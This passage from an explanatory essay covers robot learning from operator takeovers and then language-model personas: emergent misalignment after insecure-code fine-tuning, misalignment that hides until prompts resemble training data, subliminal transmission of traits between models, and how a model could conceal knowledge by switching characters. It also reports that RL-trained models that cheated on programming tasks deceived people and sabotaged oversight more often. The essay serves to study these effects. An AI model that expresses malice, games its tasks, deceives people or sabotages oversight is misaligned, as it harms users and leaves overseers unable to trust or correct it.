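Takeovers can distort these estimates too. If operators always step in and recover when the policy tips a cup, the recorded attempts end well, and the value function may learn that tipping a cup adds only a few steps. It would then overrate the policy's actions just before the takeover, because a robot working alone has no operator to correct its mistakes.

*ROVE* (2026) is a successor to RECAP for humanoid robots. When operators take over a humanoid, they first have to match their posture to the robot's, and in this phase they often hesitate, pull the hand back or make the situation worse. ROVE adds a penalty equal to 500 steps at the end of this phase, so the value function learns to assign low values to the states leading up to the recovery, even if the attempt eventually succeeds. ROVE also evaluates the operators' later actions, whereas RECAP would label them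 all positive.

The researchers tested ROVE on wiping a whiteboard and putting bread in a toaster. Cloning all the operators' corrections worked worse than using only the original demonstrations, and the robot often hesitated as the operators had. Over three rounds of data collection, ROVE's success rate rose from 45% to 80% on the whiteboard and from 57% to 87% with the toaster. The penalty's placement seems to matter. In a version that calculated advantages over 50 steps, moving the penalty to the start of the takeover lowered success on the whiteboard from 65% to 50%, a difference of three attempts out of 20.

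ROVE's value function is also deliberately optimistic, because training penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. This makes sense if poor results come from clumsy operators, since the robot can learn to do better, but it is risky if good results come from luck. If underestimates count nine times as much as overestimates, the gamble's estimated value rises from 1 to 5, which equals the safe action's value.

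*Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026) describes a way to label actions as good or bad without a value function. When the robot is about to fail, the operator stops it, moves it back to an earlier point and demonstrates what it should have done from there. The policy's abandoned actions get a negative label and the operator's replacements get a positive one. Both start from the same situation, so the labels record which actions the operator preferred there. When the robot works alone, the program predicts actions under both labels and shifts the positive prediction slightly further from the negative one.

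On a task that required plugging in a network cable, this method succeeded in 70% of 30 attempts, compared with 60% for a version of RECAP trained on the same episodes. The difference is only three attempts, but this method also did better after each earlier round of data collection. The method still depends on the operator's judgment. Some mistakes also leave the scene in a state the operator cannot restore, and the system then records only an ordinary correction, without a negative example.

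## Authors and personas in language models

Pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, is behavior cloning on text. The model predicts the next token of a document from the text before it. The text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the demonstrators are the millions of people who wrote the documents. Pretraining uses the logarithmic loss for discrete actions.

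Most documents do not describe their authors, but their wording gives evidence about who wrote them. The text so far changes each possible author's weight in the model's prediction, just as a robot's remembered actions change each demonstrator's weight. Suppose that 1% of the people on a health forum are doctors, and that doctors use certain technical phrases ten times as often as everyone else. One such phrase raises the probability that a doctor is writing to about 9%, and two independent ones raise it to about 50%. The model then predicts more of what doctors would write, even on subjects the text has not yet mentioned.

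One document can contain several speakers. To continue a novel, a language model has to predict what each character would say, so it may reproduce the behavior of fictional people. A persona is a character, with traits and beliefs, that a language model can simulate.

### Inferring a truthful author

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, used personas to explain how a model can tell truth from falsehood when its training text contains both without labels. A model that only repeated the most frequent statement would state popular myths as fact. The researchers proposed that truthful authors in different fields share features, such as a formal style, and that the model learns to represent these authors as a group. The model would then continue a text truthfully when the text seems to come from that group.

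They tested this with Alpaca, a model that follows instructions, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Before Alpaca answered a question, a simple classifier predicted from the model's internal activity whether the answer would be true. The classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, peaked at about 65%, better than guessing but far from reliable.

Fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) gave stronger evidence. After training on true answers to some TruthfulQA questions, Alpaca answered 74% of the others truthfully, up from 39%. Training on false answers lowered the figure to 10%. The questions were factually unrelated, so the model could not have transferred facts from one to another. Training on two ordinary question sets did not help. But many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, so part of the gain may come from learning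 to say no. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthful training raised the score only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error.

Joshi and colleagues also trained a small model from scratch on equations by four invented authors. Each arithmetic symbol had a true meaning and a false one, such as addition and subtraction. In one dataset, two authors used the true meaning at least 80% of the time for every symbol, and the other two used it at most 20% of the time. In the other dataset, each author was truthful about a different set of symbols. A classifier could more easily predict whether the model's answers would be true with the first dataset, where the truthful authors formed a group. In a related test, the model could also extend a new author's truthfulness to symbols that author had never used, but reliably only when the data contained such a group. A model that relies on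 a persona can therefore apply it to subjects a source has never written about, which it could not do by selecting sources by subject.

### The persona selection model

After pretraining, developers train the model on dialogues between a user and an AI assistant. They call this stage post-training. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that the assistant is still a persona. According to these researchers at the AI company Anthropic, pretraining teaches the model many possible characters, and post-training shifts probability towards characters who would give the responses in the training data. If c is a character, x a prompt and y the response in the data, the update is

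p(c | x, y) ∝ p(c) p(y | x, c)

Here p(c) is the character's weight before the example, and the prompt alone does not change it. Suppose the prompt is an ordinary programming request and the response contains a security hole that nobody asked for. The weights below are invented.

| Character | Chance of writing the hole | Weight before | After one example | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and kind | 5% | 98.9% | 83% | 2% |
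| Careless but kind | 90% | 1.0% | 15% | 90% |
| Malicious | 90% | 0.1% | 2% | 9% |

More examples of the same kind would not change the relative weight of the careless and malicious characters, because both predict the code equally well. That weight depends on how plausible each character was beforehand. The malicious character can therefore keep a small weight after any amount of training on bad code, and its influence will show when someone asks about a different subject.

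According to Marks and colleagues, post-training leaves a distribution over characters rather than one consistent assistant character, and the conversation can shift that distribution further. They also accept that post-training can teach abilities no earlier character had, such as the syntax for operating a particular software tool, and that the model can fall out of character or portray a character badly.

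Some of their evidence involves no demonstrations of the behavior. They cite an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model used German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so, which means that a description of a character had worked much as demonstrations would.

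### Training on insecure code

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a model to write insecure code could also make it express malice in conversations unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced this at OpenAI with 6,000 programming requests. They tested GPT-4o on 44 prompts, such as a question about what it would do as ruler of the world, and counted a response as misaligned if it showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

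They also trained models on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every wrong dataset led to broad misalignment, but the correct versions did not. A model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly.

To find the cause, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. They looked for features that had become more active after the harmful training, then strengthened or weakened each one as the model answered. The most influential feature normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the retrained models. This is good evidence that fine-tuning had drawn on characters from pretraining.

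*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on four openly available models. In one model, strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. Strengthening randomly chosen features had almost no effect. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text that activated the influential features and found stories about villains and domination.

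However, training on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, while training on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. This is consistent with the persona selection model, because a story about a villain is not evidence about how the assistant behaves. But the questions and answers differed from the documents in phrasing as well as format, and Vetter and colleagues could not tell which difference mattered.

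Wang and colleagues found a result that is harder to reconcile with literal Bayesian updating. They trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then reduced its misalignment to 0.1% by training it on about 120 examples of secure code. If every example counted as equal evidence, 120 secure examples could hardly outweigh 6,000 insecure ones. But training changes a network step by step, so recent examples can count for much more than earlier ones. Bayes' rule may therefore predict the direction of a change better than its size.

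### Asking for the bad behavior

If the user asks for insecure code, writing it is weak evidence about the assistant's character. Suppose all three characters in the table's example would comply with such a request 95% of the time. The response then leaves their weights unchanged.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) turned this into a training method. They trained the model on examples that each included an instruction asking for the unwanted trait, then tested it without that instruction. In a simple demonstration, they trained GPT-4.1 on answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training data included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

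For emergent misalignment, the instruction was "You are a malicious, evil assistant." It greatly reduced the broad misalignment caused by training on three datasets, but the models still learned the narrow behavior, such as writing insecure code. One dataset contained only unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, so training on even harmless answers can lead to misalignment.

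An instruction that described subtle errors in the code worked, but a similar one that only said users often ask for code did not. Tan and colleagues' explanation is that training changes the model less when the instruction already makes the response likely. For a choice between two responses, the gradient of the loss with respect to the log-odds has magnitude 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the recorded response. Raising p from 5% to 95% makes this gradient 19 times smaller.

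This explanation is compatible with personas but does not require them. An instruction that changes who is speaking also changes which responses are surprising. In one test, the researchers first taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. The instruction "You are Bob" then worked about as well as asking for Spanish directly. The effect was weaker in a matching test with a character called Alice, who used capitals.

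*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that such methods can hide misalignment instead of removing it. After training on a dataset in which users requested insecure code for teaching, GPT-4.1 gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. The rate rose to 7.1% when the researchers reworded the questions to resemble the teaching requests. GPT-4o showed hardly any such effect.

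Models trained on a mix of good and bad data also still misbehaved when prompts resembled the bad data. When 90% of the examples were insecure code and the rest were helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on standard tests. Asking it to format its answers as a Python string, as in the coding examples, raised this to 25%. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was poisonous fish recipes and the rest was safe recipes without fish. The model behaved well unless a question mentioned fishing or the sea.

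These results suggest that the model learned different characters for different contexts. But the wording of a cue sometimes seems to matter more than its meaning. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Later, an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters could also make the model identify as Hitler.

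### Is it a persona, or similarity to the training data?

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) offer a rival explanation. They measured how far each test prompt was from the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal activity. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the fine-tuned models gave less harmful answers to prompts further from the data (average rank correlation −0.73). Models that were only instructed to be evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind.

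Li and colleagues also rewrote training examples without changing their content, turning advice into code or code into advice. This reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. They conclude that the models do not acquire a general evil persona.

Their evidence counts against a character that takes over every conversation equally, but less against the persona selection model, which allows the context to change the character. Distance predicts where the training will have an effect, but it does not explain why learning to write insecure code should produce malice in particular. The effect of format is harder to explain with the persona account, because dangerous medical advice would seem to reveal much the same character whether it appears in a sentence or inside a program.

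Distance also matters in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, for which Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 120 models under different system prompts, the instructions that come before a conversation. One behavior they taught was mentioning goblins. When they taught it under "You are a helpful assistant," it spread widely to conversations with other prompts, but when they used some other prompts, it appeared mostly under the prompt used in training.

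Before this training, the researchers compared the model's internal activity under each prompt with its activity under the default one. The more the two differed, the less the behavior spread, with average correlations of 0.72 and 0.59 for the two models tested. The researchers propose that a default persona influences all the others, so changing it changes them too.

To test this by intervention, they first used unrelated web text to train a model to respond under a playful prompt as it did by default, then taught it a new behavior under that prompt. Their measure of how narrowly a behavior stays in its training context fell from 26.0 to 5.6 for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and from 62 to 51 for goblins. The experiment shows that making two contexts more alike helps behavior spread between them, but it does not establish that what they share is a character.

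Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how much behavior spreads from one subject to another. Let p be the share of unsafe or sycophantic answers on the training subject and q the share on another subject. Across five models and many training settings, the two followed approximately

Φ⁻¹(q) = α + β Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The slope β shows how strongly the behavior spreads. For sycophancy it was close to one and α was close to zero, so the models were about as sycophantic on new subjects as on the old one.

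For unsafe advice, the slope depended on which layers the researchers trained. From medical to do-it-yourself advice, it was 0.63 when they trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. Suppose unsafe answers rise from 50% to 84% on medical questions and start at 10% on do-it-yourself questions. A slope of 0.63 would raise the do-it-yourself rate to 26%, and a slope of 0.37 would raise it to 18%.

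The training examples were the same in both cases, so they were the same evidence about who would write such advice. If training only updated an estimate of the assistant's character, a behavior learned equally well should have spread equally far whichever layers were chosen. The persona account therefore needs to cover how the network learns as well as what its examples imply.

### How much does the persona explain?

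Marks and colleagues list model behavior that looks unlike that of any human character. Examples include answers that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, answers that reverse themselves twice on whether 3 + 5 = 8, and strings of apparent nonsense that can make models comply with harmful requests. They suggest that in such cases the model is simulating the assistant badly, like an author who gets a fact wrong in a character's speech. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since almost any strange behavior could be explained as bad simulation.

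A further experiment had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write outside the assistant's role by continuing a user's message instead of answering it. In the message, the user promised the model a probability puzzle if a coin came up heads and a request for help with mass poisoning if it came up tails. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Before post-training, the same model gave the two results about equal probability across many versions of the test.

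If a model only simulated authors, there would be no reason for it to predict that coins will land in the assistant's favor. Marks and colleagues consider several explanations, including that the assistant's traits may carry over to other characters and that the network itself may have acquired preferences. They do not think the evidence settles the question.

They also describe how a model could deceive people without simulating a liar. Suppose it can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Post-training rewards it for denying knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a dishonest Alice, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics came up. Bob would be telling the truth, but the system would still be concealing information it has. Studying each character separately would miss this, because the deception comes from how the system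 chooses between them.

### When the demonstrator is another model

Language models increasingly learn from text that other models wrote. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told a model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed everything except numbers and simple punctuation, then trained a second copy of the original model on the result. When asked for its favorite animal, the copy chose owls more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The researchers call this subliminal learning.

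Misalignment spread in the same way. A teacher that had learned to write insecure code produced number sequences, and the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the rest gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time, roughly ten times as often as students of well-behaved teachers. Training on correct solutions to school math problems had a similar effect, even after the researchers filtered out solutions that showed any sign of misalignment.

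Persona inference does not explain this well. If the numbers contained readable evidence about their author, other models should be able to use it too, but the trait usually spread only when teacher and student started from the same base model. Under Bayes' rule, the same evidence should also change a model's beliefs about the author whether the model is trained on the numbers or reads them in its prompt. But the trait did not spread when the researchers put the numbers in the prompt.

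Cloud and colleagues give a different explanation, which depends on the shared starting point. Suppose the teacher has taken one small training step that changed its parameters by Δ and reduced its loss. Let J describe how a small change in the parameters alters the outputs on some unrelated data. The teacher's outputs on these data then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is a small positive number. The overlap between the two changes is

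Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction or, at worst, perpendicular to it. Unless the movement is exactly perpendicular, a small enough step also reduces the teacher's original loss, even if the data are unrelated to that loss.

The effect can occur without personas. The researchers trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits and gave it extra outputs with no assigned meaning. A student network trained only to match these extra outputs on random images became good at recognizing digits if both networks had started from the same parameters.

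Personas may still play a part in language models. If a feature for a malicious character slightly affects which numbers a model writes, copying those numbers could strengthen the feature in a student with the same internal structure. The persona would then spread through training without the student inferring it from the content of the text.

### Copying authors who know more or less

Even a model that identifies a text's author perfectly may express the wrong degree of confidence. The essay *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* traces this to differences between the information the author has and the information the model has. Suppose guidebook writers always know when a museum opens and state the time without hedging. A model without that information correctly gives nine o'clock a probability of 60% and ten o'clock 40%. Its best prediction is still a flat statement of one time or the other,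 because no writer in the data expressed doubt.

The model will be wrong 48% of the time at temperature 1 and 40% of the time with greedy sampling, and it will sound equally certain in both cases. Its probabilities are well calibrated as predictions of what an author will write, but its statements are too confident for a speaker who does not know the answer.

In general, if u is something the author knows and the model does not, the prediction for action a is

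p(a | s) = Σᵤ p(u | s) p(a | s, u)

Sampling from this distribution is the same as guessing u and then acting as if the guess were known to be true. Once the guess is in the text, self-delusion can make the model more certain of it. A robot does not learn to look for a block from an operator who already knew where it was. Similarly, a model that copies someone who rarely needs to ask will ask too rarely, and it will give no sign that information is missing.

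Copying authors who know less has the opposite effect. The model may ask questions whose answers it could already work out, then make a decision no better than theirs. One model can make both errors if its authors know more than it does about one subject and less about another. The difference can also be in skill rather than facts. A model that is worse at mental arithmetic than its authors will use a calculator too rarely, even though it has the same numbers.

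### Where reinforcement learning changes the comparison

Reinforcement learning can correct such errors because it scores what the model does instead of how closely it matches an author. But the correction depends on the reward. If a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and admitting ignorance both earn 0, guessing never lowers the score. If a wrong answer instead loses 1 point, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* warns that a flawed reward can encourage other unwanted behavior.

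Developers often add a penalty that keeps the new policy π close to the pretrained one, π₀. If r is the reward and λ the strength of the penalty, they maximize

E[r(x, y)] − λ KL(π ‖ π₀)

and the best policy is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / λ)

This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reward term in place of the evidence about the author. Suppose a response has a probability of 1% after pretraining and earns a reward of 1, while all others earn 0. Its probability rises to 7% with λ = 0.5 and to above 99% with λ = 0.1. A strong penalty therefore leaves much of the authors' mixture in place, but when the penalty is weak, the reward largely determines what the model writes, even if few authors would have written it.

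Reinforcement learning may still select a persona. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning, for wrong answers. In several fields, this made it broadly misaligned, and its reasoning sometimes mentioned characters such as a "bad boy persona." A reward contains far less information than a written demonstration, so the researchers suspect the training drew on a character the model already had. Models that learned to cheat on real programming tasks did not become broadly misaligned by the main test, but they deceived people and sabotaged oversight more often.

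Marks and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning can also produce skilled behavior without demonstrators. Programs that started from random parameters have learned to play superhuman chess and Go without any human games. The researchers saw no sign that personas became a worse guide to their models during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. They expect much larger training runs to give models more opportunity to develop goals that belong to no persona, especially in work for which human authors offer no example, such as running hundreds of factories directly.
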